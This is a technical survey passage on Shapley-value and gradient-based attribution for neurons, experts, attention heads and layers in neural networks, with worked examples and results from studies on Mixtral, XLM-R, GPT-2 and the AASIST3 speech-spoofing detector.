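In networks with 200 neurons, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced the regularized networks to chance accuracy but left the unregularized networks at 50%. Removing the other 160 did not affect the accuracy of the regularized networks and slightly lowered that of the unregularized ones. Regularization had made the networks rely on a few neurons.

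To measure this concentration, Dixit and colleagues squared each neuron's score c, so that positive and negative scores could not cancel, and divided by the total. They then computed the entropy of the resulting shares and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$p_i=\frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2},\qquad D=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

D is 1 when all N neurons have scores of equal size and 0 when only one neuron has a nonzero score. The digit 9 had the highest D, and the digit 1, which is a straight line, had the lowest. The network relied on similar sets of neurons for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

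Engineers often prune a network by deleting the neurons with the smallest weights. In unregularized networks with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, a neuron's average weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation was stronger in larger networks and high under regularization, especially L1. Weight size can therefore substitute for Shapley values only in some networks.

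#### The experts of Mixtral

The second network was Mixtral 8x7B, whose 256 experts were the players. Its router sends each token to two of the eight experts in a layer. Dixit and colleagues used a version compressed to four bits per weight to save time. They drew 1,000 orderings, which required up to 256,000 evaluations. The run took just under nine days on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, or about three seconds per evaluation if all 256,000 were run.

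They calculated separate scores for nine tasks:

| Domain | Tasks | Test items | Accuracy of the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | addition and subtraction of 7-digit numbers, multiplication of 4-digit numbers | 30 pairs of numbers per task | about 90% for addition and subtraction, about 55% for multiplication |
| Language | naming the language of a sentence in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish | 15 sentences per language | 100%, except that it took 4 of the 15 Spanish sentences for Latin |
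| Facts | naming the capital of a country | 30 countries | 70% |

The early layers mattered for every task. Apart from these, arithmetic relied most on the middle layers, while the capitals task relied on the first and last layers and very little on the middle. In the first six layers, the experts' scores correlated strongly between all nine tasks. In the later layers, the scores still correlated between tasks from the same domain, but much less between tasks from different domains.

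Removing one expert in an early layer reduced average accuracy over all tasks, originally 87.8%, by 16%. Removing all seven other experts in that layer caused no significant drop.

Dixit and colleagues then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them, and it did slightly better without the lowest-scoring expert. Removing the five lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 4%, and removing the lowest 70 reduced it by 14%. Removing only the highest-scoring expert reduced accuracy about as much as removing the lowest 70, and without the top 40 the model solved none of the problems.

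The word problems are a fairly demanding test because they differ from the sums used to calculate the scores. But they don't separate arithmetic from everything else a model needs to answer a question. Some of the top 40 experts probably belong to the early layers that served every task, and a model without them would fail at capitals too. The test sets are also small, with 30 items per task, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes accuracy by about three points. Dixit and colleagues reduced this problem in arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers.

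#### A face generator

The third network generates pictures of faces from random numbers. Dixit and colleagues trained it on photographs of celebrities and scored all 1,987 of its filters on 32 generated faces, so each filter's score is a set of 32 images.

The filters in the first layer affected large features of the face, and those in later layers affected edges and textures. Classifiers usually have the opposite arrangement, because they start from pixels and end with whole objects. The last layer had three filters, one each for red, green and blue.

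They grouped filters with similar score images. Standard clustering methods failed, so they treated the correlations between the images as links in a graph and searched it for tightly connected groups. Removing a whole group often had a recognisable effect:

- Without one group, a brown-haired person became blond, and without another, a blond person became brunette.
- Without the group for teeth, an open smile became a closed one, and the face still looked real.
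- Without the groups for both teeth and eyes, a dark shape appeared around the eyes.

The name given to a group of filters depends heavily on interpretation. In the faces with changed hair, the network drew blond hair when the "brown hair" filters were missing. Those filters may darken hair that would otherwise be light, or they may choose between two colours, and either function would produce the same score image. Dixit and colleagues say that the method shows what a unit does but not how.

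### Attention heads

Attention heads are an obvious choice of players in a transformer. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, scored them to address a problem in multilingual models. Training a model of fixed size on more languages eventually makes it worse at all of them. Held and Yang suspected that some heads learn patterns specific to one language and introduce noise in others. If so, those heads would have negative scores and one could switch them off.

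They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples only. They gave each head a gate that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. The payoff was accuracy on 512 examples in the target language, minus the accuracy with all the heads switched off. Since they cared only about the sign of a score, their bandit rule stopped sampling a head as soon as it was very probably not harmful. They then removed every head whose score was very probably below zero. Three separate runs picked the same heads to remove.

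Unlike Ghorbani and Zou, they stopped each ordering when fewer than half the heads remained, whatever the accuracy at that point, to give more influence to networks that are mostly intact. But a transformer can still work reasonably well with half its heads missing, so the skipped contributions need not be close to zero. The scores average over only the larger coalitions and no longer have to add up to the full payoff.

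The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages. Removing between four and nine heads improved accuracy in every language, by 1.59 points on average, while removing the same number of random heads usually lowered it. The second task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Accuracy improved in 6 of the 13 languages and stayed the same in the other 7 because none of their heads had a clearly negative score. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of the gain has little to do with the scores.

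One head, the fifth in layer six, had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In a Swahili example, it linked the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live". On the sentence task, the English scores worked almost as well in other languages, probably because they led to removing this head. But on the word-labelling task, every head had a positive score for English, so the English scores gave no reason to remove any.

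Held and Yang estimate that their Shapley calculation took about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based method, and several days on one graphics processor. The gradient method ranks heads by how sensitive the loss is to them, whatever the direction, so it can't distinguish a harmful head from a helpful one. On the sentence task, using it left accuracy about the same in most languages, though in Chinese it matched the result from Shapley values.

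Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same scores to find out whether a model handles related points of grammar with the same heads. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". It covers 67 constructions. They trained a light add-on for BERT and RoBERTa to pick the grammatical sentence, and took its accuracy as the payoff.

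Each construction then had a list of 144 scores, one per head, and Fekete and Bjerva grouped constructions with similar lists into ten clusters. Six of the clusters largely matched between the two models, and many contained constructions that linguists also group together. One cluster contained rules about words like "himself", and another contained questions in which a word has moved to the front of the sentence.

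The test of the clusters was to remove the ten highest-scoring heads for one construction and measure the loss on the others. If a cluster reflects shared heads, constructions inside it should show a larger loss than those outside. In BERT, this difference was significant for three of the six clusters. For the other three, the knowledge may be spread over more than ten heads, or the clusters may be poor.

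There are reasons to prefer the second explanation for at least some of BERT's clusters. One cluster contained 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine different areas of grammar. Because the clustering algorithm starts from random positions, Fekete and Bjerva also repeated it 100 times to see how well the new clusters matched the original ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, RoBERTa's clusters scored 0.77, BERT's scored 0.50, and random clusters scored about 0.28. They also note that replacing heads with zeros may itself have caused some of the damage.

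Comparing whole lists of scores requires more accuracy than pruning does. Held and Yang needed only the signs of the scores for a few strongly negative heads, so rough values for the others did no harm. In a comparison of whole lists, errors in the scores of unimportant heads also matter, because they can put a construction in the wrong cluster. The bandit shortcut, which Fekete and Bjerva also used, saves computation by stopping once the sign of a score is clear, so it leaves the size of the score less certain.

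### Queries, keys and values

The games described so far have too many players for an exact calculation. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses a game with only three players, all inside a single attention head. A head turns each token into a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values are the information that the head combines. These three channels are the players, and the paper examines how much of the head's effect comes through each.

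They use two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A channel in the coalition takes its numbers from the clean prompt, and the other channels take theirs from the corrupted prompt. Three players have eight coalitions, so eight runs of the head are enough. If S stands for the payoff, and its subscript lists the channels that are clean, the share of the query is

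$$\phi_Q=\tfrac13(S_Q-S_\emptyset)+\tfrac16(S_{QK}-S_K)+\tfrac16(S_{QV}-S_V)+\tfrac13(S_{QKV}-S_{KV}).$$

These are the same weights as in the game with three employees. The three channels' shares add up to the difference between the fully clean and the fully corrupted head.

Saurez and colleagues measure a coalition's payoff by how far the head's output moves along a direction that separates two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome". To find this direction, they feed each answer into the model on its own and subtract the resulting activations in the last layer. The payoff covers the head's direct effect on the answer, not the model's answer itself or what later heads do with the head's output.

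They applied the game to GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, for which earlier research had identified the important heads. Name Mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, got most of their credit through the query. S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, got theirs mainly through the key. Credit was split similarly for heads with similar roles, although the calculation used no information about those roles.

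Saurez and colleagues use the shares as weights when they estimate how much one component influences another through a given head. The resulting circuits were about as good as those from a standard gradient method and somewhat worse than those from a stronger one. They considered only the last token of the prompt and ignored the rescaling the model applies between layers. The shares have no sampling error, but they are exact only for this payoff and this pair of prompts.

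### Pruning and continual learning

Pruning makes a network smaller or faster by deleting parts of it. This poses a problem for component scores, because they describe the loss when a component is removed entirely, while many pruning methods only damage it. *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, a bachelor's thesis (Marini, 2026), examines a method that sets two out of every four neighbouring weights to zero. Some graphics processors can run the pruned model faster, but its predictions get worse. Marini therefore leaves the most important layers untouched and prunes the rest.

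The players are the layers, each with its attention and feed-forward parts. In one version of the game, a layer outside the coalition is removed entirely. In the other, it is pruned in the way that Marini intends to prune the final model. The second version consistently gave a better choice of layers to protect. In Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers, sparing two layers cut the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about two thirds. Scoring each layer's attention and feed-forward parts separately did not help, and with the original removal rule it made the choice worse.

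In *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) prune networks in which every connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight. People use these networks partly because a small one can be rewritten as a formula. The usual pruning method scores a node by the size of the curves attached to it, so the score changes with the range of the test inputs. Fan and colleagues instead use Shapley values to score the nodes of one layer at a time. They calculate exact values for layers with fewer than eight nodes and sample orderings for wider ones. They pair each sampled ordering with its reverse, so that a node that comes early in one comes late in the other, which reduces the sampling error.

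In 50 runs on each of four test functions, the Shapley ranking of the nodes stayed much more stable than the usual ranking when the test inputs came from only half of the original range. The networks also made smaller errors after pruning and retraining. A weakness is that the payoff is the network's average output, not its accuracy. One of the test functions multiplies two inputs that lie symmetrically around zero, so its average is about zero. The scores of all the nodes in a layer must then add up to roughly zero, even if the network has learned the function well.

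Continual learning uses the highest-scoring components instead of the lowest-scoring ones. A network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones, because training on a new task overwrites the weights they relied on. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) score the filters of an image classifier after each task, with the same replacement rule and shortcuts as Ghorbani and Zou. They freeze the weights of the top filters, for instance a tenth of the network if there are ten tasks, and leave the others free to learn the next task. The method stores no old images and adds no new parts to the network.

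On a dataset of 1,000 image classes split into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy when it had to tell the classes of all the tasks apart. DyTox, a method that stores 20,000 old images, reached 40.15%. With 50 tasks, the network reached 25.6% and DyTox 24.5%. These results compare complete training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking the filters by Shapley value.

Freezing requires a correct list of the top filters, not exact scores. But the network uses only those filters for the old task, so they also have to work as a group, which a ranking of individual filters does not guarantee. If two filters can each perform the same essential function, they split the credit for it, and both may fall just below the cutoff. The frozen group would then lack that function.

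## Treating a hidden layer as the input, and gradient shortcuts

Removing combinations of components can take millions of runs of the network, as it did for Inception-v3. Another approach takes less computation by treating a hidden layer as the input to the layers after it. If h stands for the layers up to some point and g for the rest, the network is f(x) = g(h(x)). A researcher can run h, use the activations h(x) as features, and explain g with ordinary SHAP.

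### Cutting the network at a layer

The units of the chosen layer are the players. Background inputs pass through h, and their activations replace those of the units outside the coalition, so each new coalition requires running only g. The scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output over the background.

The simplest case is a linear g. *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (Leblanc and Germain, 2022) presents small networks whose hidden neurons can take only two values. One of them predicts house prices with five hidden neurons. The first neuron adds 1.27 (in units of $100,000) if the median household income on the block is above $65,460, and another adds 0.60 if it is above $28,200. The network sums these amounts, so SHAP's formula for linear models applies, with the neurons in place of the features. If 10%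 of blocks are above the higher threshold, the first neuron's score is 1.27 × 0.9 = 1.14 on a block above it and 1.27 × (−0.1) = −0.13 on any other block.

These two neurons also show how the cut can produce impossible activations. A coalition may contain the first neuron, which is on, while the second takes the value "off" from another block. The income would then have to be both above $65,460 and below $28,200. This is harmless here because g only adds up the neurons, but it can do harm in a deep network.

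In PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, SHAP's gradient explainer accepts a model together with one of its layers and returns scores for that layer's input. Scoring the units that layer 4 produces therefore requires naming layer 5. SHAP's deep explainer accepts the same pair, and its documentation recommends 100 background samples for a good estimate and 1,000 for a very good one. SHAP's worked example, *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)*, explains an image classifier at its seventh layer. The stated reason is that a layer closer to the output is easier to explain than the pixels.

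### What the cut requires

The equation f(x) = g(h(x)) holds only if every path from the input to the output crosses the cut. Suppose a layer computes 2x, and a skip connection goes around the layer and adds x to the result. If x is 3 and the background is 0, the output rises by 9, but the layer's activation accounts for only 6. The researcher must either make the skip connection a player too or accept that the scores cover only part of the change. In a network with parallel branches for images and text, the cut has to go through both.

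Each block in a transformer adds its result to a running sum through a skip connection. A valid cut takes the whole running sum at some point, so the players are the individual numbers in that sum, not heads or feed-forward blocks. The players can instead be the terms of the sum, one for each head and feed-forward block so far and one for the original token, but each term then keeps its value from the full run. Removing an early head takes its own term out of the sum without changing the terms of later heads that used it as input.

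Ghorbani and Zou's objection about interactions with other layers applies even to a valid cut. Suppose unit A in layer 2 sends a signal to unit B in layer 4, and the output is 1 only if both work. A cut at layer 2 gives A a score of 1, because B belongs to g and always works. A cut at layer 4 also gives B a score of 1. If both are players in the same game, each gets 1/2, because neither produces the output alone. Every cut divides the same total, so adding scores from different layers counts the same credit more than once, and a ranking that mixes layers is hard to interpret.

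### Passing credit through a chain of models

DeepSHAP can score the units of many layers in one pass from the output back to the input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends it to chains of different models, such as a bank's model that uses a credit score from another company's model.

Suppose an applicant's credit score is 700 and a comparison applicant's is 600. The bank's method attributes 0.2 of the difference between its predictions for them to the credit score, which is 0.002 per point. If the credit company attributes 80 of the 100 points to payment history and 20 to the age of the accounts, these features receive 0.16 and 0.04. Neither company has to show the other its model. DeepSHAP repeats the calculation for many comparison applicants and averages the results.

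At every stage, the shares add up to the difference in the final output. When the models in the chain are layers of one network, the intermediate shares are scores for its hidden units. In a simulated version of the bank example, DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than the best sampling methods and identified features that were about as important.

However, the shares can depend on how the chain groups its calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product of three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. Shapley's rule applied to the whole function gives each input 1/3. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, the layer-by-layer method gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though the function is the same. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this limitation. They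 suggest DeepSHAP for debugging and finding leads, but exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

Dividing by the change in an intermediate value causes another problem. Suppose payment history adds 80 points to the credit score and a recent loan subtracts 80. The score doesn't change, so the formula gives both features zero credit. If the loan subtracts 79 points instead, payment history gets 0.16 again.

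### Integrated gradients

Another group of methods uses the gradient of the output with respect to an activation, which is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives this rate for every activation.

A gradient describes only the point at which one measures it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline y′ to the actual values y:

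$$IG_i=(y_i-y'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}\big(y'+\alpha(y-y')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to F(y) − F(y′). This property is called completeness and corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, whereas a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image would take 10,000 runs of the network.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect integrated gradients to Shapley values by splitting each feature into m small steps and making every step a player. With one step per feature, the result is the ordinary Shapley value, in which a feature jumps from its baseline to its actual value. As m grows, a typical random order advances all the features at nearly the same rate, so the path approaches a straight line from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the scores then approach integrated gradients, which economists call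 the Aumann-Shapley value. The finer division changes the scores, as splitting a component into two players does.

The 2017 paper also claimed that only methods based on such paths satisfy completeness and three other properties. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this claim is false. The claim relies on a theorem about sharing costs, which never fall when demand rises, but a network's output can fall when an input rises. They restored the result by adding the condition that no input gets negative credit when the function never decreases.

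### A function with four different sets of scores

If a layer has two units with activations y₁ and y₂, and the rest of the network computes F = y₁ × y₂², then moving both activations from a baseline of 0 to their actual value of 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

For the Shapley value, neither unit earns anything alone and together they earn 1, so each gets 1/2. For integrated gradients, both activations equal α along the straight line. The gradient for y₁ is y₂² = α², whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The gradient for y₂ is 2y₁y₂ = 2α², which gives 2/3. A simpler method, gradient times activation, uses only the gradient at the end point:

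| Method | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Single removal | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each of these results is numerically correct. The Shapley value uses y₁ and y₂ only at 0 and 1, which squaring doesn't change, so its game is the same as for y₁ × y₂. Integrated gradients also use the values in between, where the square makes the output more sensitive to y₂ than to y₁. Gradient times activation extends the slope at the end point back to zero, so it overestimates how far the output would fall.

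The method of small steps connects the first two rows. With m steps per unit, the share of y₁ is (2m + 1)/(6m), which is 1/2 for one step, 5/12 for two and 0.35 for ten, and approaches 1/3 as m grows.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree for every baseline and end point exactly when the function is a sum of terms of two kinds. Each term must either be a product in which no variable appears more than once or depend on a single variable. So the two methods agree on y₁ × y₂ and on y₁ + y₂², but not on y₁ × y₂². The layers after a cut in a real network will rarely have this form.

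### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. The input still moves along a straight line from its baseline, for instance from a black image to a photograph. The conductance of a hidden unit y is the part of the credit that flows through y:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

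At each point on the line, the formula multiplies the effect of input i on the unit by the effect of the unit on the output. Then it adds the results for all inputs. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this sum simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

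In practice, one moves the input in small steps, multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to y at each step by the change in y since the previous step, and adds up the products. If every path from input to output passes through the layer, the conductances of its units add up to the total change in the output.

Conductance can differ from integrated gradients on the same layer because the activations need not move in a straight line when the input does. In the example above, suppose y₁ = x and y₂ = x², where the input x rises from 0 to 1. Both activations start at 0 and end at 1, but y₂ is smaller than y₁ in between. The conductances are 1/5 and 4/5, whereas integrated gradients on the layer gives 1/3 and 2/3. Conductance therefore depends on the layers before the cut as well as those after it. Its advantage is that every combination of activations along the path comes from a single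 input, although that input, such as a half-darkened photograph, may be unlike any training image.

Gradient times activation fails in two situations that conductance handles correctly. If the output is min(y, 1) and y is 2, the gradient at y = 2 is zero, so gradient times activation assigns y a score of 0, even though raising y from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Conductance assigns it 1. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.1, the output is 0.1. Gradient times activation assigns y a score of 1.1, while conductance assigns it 0.1.

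Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of removing single filters from an image classifier. On 100 images, the correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. They argue that the comparison favours gradient times activation because removing one filter is much like measuring a gradient. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters.

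In a digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from the baseline and checked whether the sum of those units' scores predicted the change in output. Conductance did no better than a single gradient multiplied by each unit's difference from the baseline, and the single-gradient method ran about 40 times faster. The researchers warn against generalising this result, because the single gradient fails when a unit's effect levels off.

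Conductance is now a standard tool. The PyTorch library Captum includes a version that uses 50 steps by default (*Layer Attribution*). Captum scores a layer's output unless the user asks for its input, so the same layer name refers to different units in Captum and SHAP. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies conductance to the neurons of a language model that judges how well a text answers a search query.

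Ghorbani and Zou object that gradient methods capture interactions only between nearby layers, mostly explain single predictions, and need a payoff that has a gradient. The limit to single predictions is easy to fix by averaging conductance over many inputs, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for classes of images. The need for a gradient is a more serious problem when the payoff is accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

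### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and records the change in the output. It needs a separate run for each component, or 144 runs for a model with 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation on the first input and a′ its activation on the second, the estimate is

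$$F(a')-F(a)\approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

Apart from the sign, this is the single-gradient score that Shrikumar and colleagues tested, with a second prompt as the baseline. It is a first-order estimate, so it treats the output as a straight-line function of the activation. In the example with y₁ × y₂², replacing y₂ with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimated drop is 2.

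The error can be much larger inside attention heads. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and scores the first 7 higher than the second. The first token then gets 99.9% of the weight, and a small change in the scores barely changes that weight. If the patched query reverses the gap, the weight on the first token drops by 99.8 percentage points, but the gradient estimate of the drop is only about 1.3 points.

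Gradient estimates can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a head's estimated effect on the answer's score is +1 directly and −1 through a later head. These sum to zero, so the head appears unimportant. But if the actual effect through the later head is only −0.4, patching the first head changes the score by 0.6.

Several repairs deal with these failures:

- For queries and keys, one can recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them.
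- For cancelling effects, one can repeat the backward pass with a different later layer blocked each time, then average the sizes of the estimates.
- For curved functions, one can average the gradient at several points between the two inputs, which is the idea behind integrated gradients.
- Instead of the slope at a non-linear step, one can use the ratio between the actual changes in its output and its input, as DeepSHAP does.

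The three-player game of Saurez and colleagues also avoids the gradient through the attention weights.

The first four repairs bring the estimate closer to the effect of patching or make the ranking more reliable, but they do not make it a Shapley value. When either of two heads can do the same job alone, even a perfect estimate of the patching effect gives both a score of zero, whereas Shapley's rule splits the credit between them.

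### Attention weights and attention flow

Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because the model already calculates them. Researchers often read them as a measure of how much each token matters. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in the degenerate case where every token receives the same amount of attention.

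The proof starts from efficiency. If a token's score is the total attention it receives, the payoff must be the total attention that all the tokens give. The weights each token gives add up to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to any coalition it joins, and its Shapley value is 1. With three tokens, all the scores would have to be 1, but the tokens might receive 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in attention. Tokens in the input layer receive attention but give none, so they would all have to score 0, which is also a contradiction.

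The proof depends on this choice of payoff. If we hold the attention weights fixed and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of the attention its members receive, the weights are trivially the Shapley values, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which each player always adds its own number.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's positive result is of this kind. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between tokens in successive layers and calculates the largest flow that can pass through them. The paper proves that each token's outgoing flow is its Shapley value if the players are all in one layer and the payoff is the total flow. The flow is calculated once, on the full network, so each token adds the same amount to every coalition. The payoff measures flow, not whether the model's prediction is correct. The proof doesn't work for players in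 different layers because blocking one would change the flow through others.

### Networks that compute Shapley values as they run

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, build networks that compute Shapley values as part of making a prediction. The basic unit evaluates a function of two to four inputs on every combination of actual and reference values, at most 16, and returns the Shapley value of each input rather than a single result.

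In the shallow version, many of these units run in parallel, and the network adds up their results. By additivity, the sums are the exact Shapley values of the whole prediction. The deep version uses the Shapley values from one layer as the inputs to the next. Wang and colleagues prove that its final scores still add up to the prediction and that missing features get a score of zero, but they don't prove that the scores are Shapley values of the whole network. As with DeepSHAP, applying Shapley's rule to each layer is not the same as applying it to the complete function.

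Developers can use the scores during training to penalise explanations that are scattered or rely on too many features. But the method requires a new network, so it can't explain an existing one. Its internal scores are also assigned to input features, such as pixels, at each successive depth, so they don't measure how much each unit contributes.

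## Explaining a second model trained on the activations

Removal games and layer cuts explain the network's own calculations. Researchers can also record the network's activations, train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict something from them, and explain the surrogate with ordinary SHAP.

This method is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. The network runs once per input, and TreeSHAP is available if the surrogate consists of decision trees. The method also leaves the network's activations unaltered, so later layers never process combinations that training did not produce. But the scores describe the surrogate, and they apply to the network only to the extent that the two are similar.

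*Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to AASIST3, a detector of synthetic speech, to find out whether its four parallel branches duplicate one another or specialise in different kinds of fake.

### The detector

AASIST3 classifies about four seconds of audio as human speech or software-generated speech. Services that identify customers by voice need such detectors. *AASIST3* (2024), by Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, introduced the design, and three of the four people behind the 2026 study also worked on it.

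An encoder converts the sound into activations arranged by frequency and time. Two attention modules process these, GAT-S across frequencies and GAT-T across time. Their results go to the four branches, B0 to B3, which share the same design and input. The network merges the branches' outputs shortly before the final decision. Since the branches start out alike, any difference in their roles arises during training, and B2 in one trained copy may not resemble B2 in another.

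Viakhirev and colleagues used the evaluation set of ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark. It contains genuine speech and fakes from 13 methods of synthesising or converting a voice, known as attacks A07 to A19. They measured performance by the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the score threshold where the fraction of fakes it accepts equals the fraction of genuine clips it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%.

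### From activations to branch shares

The calculation has six steps, and the thing that the numbers describe changes along the way.

The first step reduces each clip to 140 numbers. Viakhirev and colleagues recorded the activations of 14 components: three layers in each branch and the two attention modules. For each component, they calculated a covariance matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together over the clip. They kept the ten largest eigenvalues, each of which is the amount of variation along one of the matrix's principal directions. Together, these summarise how widely the component's activations spread. Using ten eigenvalues gave about 98% of the best accuracy score achieved with any number of eigenvalues.

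This step discards the directions and the mean. Suppose a component has two channels that vary independently, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and they stay the same if the channels swap roles. If the rest of the detector uses only the first channel, the swap may change the detector's output, but the second model cannot detect the swap. Adding 3 to every activation in the component also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the second model cannot detect that shift either, though it may change the detector's output.

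In the second step, they trained a CatBoost classifier to identify the attack from the 140 numbers. CatBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier computes a score for each of the 13 attacks and chooses the highest. It has no class for genuine speech, and its training does not use the detector's verdict.

In the third step, TreeSHAP divides the classifier's score for an attack among its inputs, which are eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the players, and a player is missing when its value is withheld from the classifier. Every branch of AASIST3 keeps running throughout. All 13 of the classifier's classes are spoofing attacks, so a positive value in the score for A09 favours A09 over the other twelve attacks. Viakhirev and colleagues nevertheless read a positive value as a push towards "spoof" and a negative one as a push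 towards "bona fide", the field's term for genuine speech.

The fourth step averages the SHAP values over clips and adds them up for each branch and each attention module. The sums are valid, but they favour the branches, because a branch contributes three components and an attention module only one. For attack A07, the leading branch, B2, has a total of 1.95, or 0.65 per component, while GAT-S has 1.50 from a single component. Per component, both attention modules score higher than every branch for all 13 attacks. The totals for B0 to B3 still look larger, which would also happen if the same information could be read from every component and the credit for it were split equally among the eigenvalues.

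The fifth step turns the total for a branch b into what the study calls a confidence score:

$$C_b=\frac{\left|\sum_{i\in b}\mathrm{mean}(\phi_i)\right|}{1+\mathrm{std}_{i\in b}\left(\mathrm{mean}(\phi_i)\right)}.$$

The numerator is the absolute value of the total, and the denominator grows when the branch's components have different values, which the researchers treat as disagreement. If three components have 0.5 each, the score is 1.5. If they have 1, 0.5 and 0, the total is the same but the score falls to 1.0. The components in the second case do not contradict each other, since none is negative, but one carries more information than the others. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a branch that lowers the classifier's score for an attack can appear as confident as one that raises it.

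The last step applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each of the six scores and divides each result by their sum. For attack A18, a score of 2.08 gives branch B1 a share of 24.2%, and 1.93 gives B2 21.0%. The shares add up to 100% whatever the scores are, so this total does not come from Shapley's efficiency property. A block with no contribution also gets a share above zero. If five blocks had a score of 1 and the sixth had 0, the sixth would still get 6.9%.

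### Four strategies

With six blocks, an equal share is 16.7%. The largest share, which Viakhirev and colleagues call the dominant share, ranged from 19.5% to 26.2%. They combined it with the detector's error to define four operational strategies, using 20% and 1% as the main dividing lines:

- Effective specialization means a low error and a high dominant share.
- Effective consensus means a low error and balanced shares.
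- Ineffective consensus means an error above 1% and balanced but weak shares.
- Flawed specialization means a high error, typically above 10%, and a high dominant share.

The main results are below, sorted by the detector's error. The totals column adds up the published SHAP sums for the six blocks.

| Attack | Equal error rate | Total of the SHAP sums | Leading branch and its share | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
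| A09 | 0.05% | 14.5 | B2, 22.9% | Effective specialization |
| A14 | 0.27% | 10.7 | B2, 26.2% | Effective specialization |
| A07 | 0.40% | 9.8 | B2, 22.6% | Effective specialization |
| A11 | 0.67% | 9.0 | B0, 19.5% | Effective consensus |
| A16 | 0.74% | 7.8 | B2, 19.8% | Effective consensus |
| A19 | 0.97% | 9.2 | B1, 20.1% | Effective specialization |
| A13 | 1.23% | 8.5 | B1, 20.5% | Ineffective specialization |
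| A15 | 2.77% | 7.7 | B2, 19.6% | Ineffective consensus |
| A08 | 3.13% | 7.0 | B1, 20.2% | Ineffective specialization |
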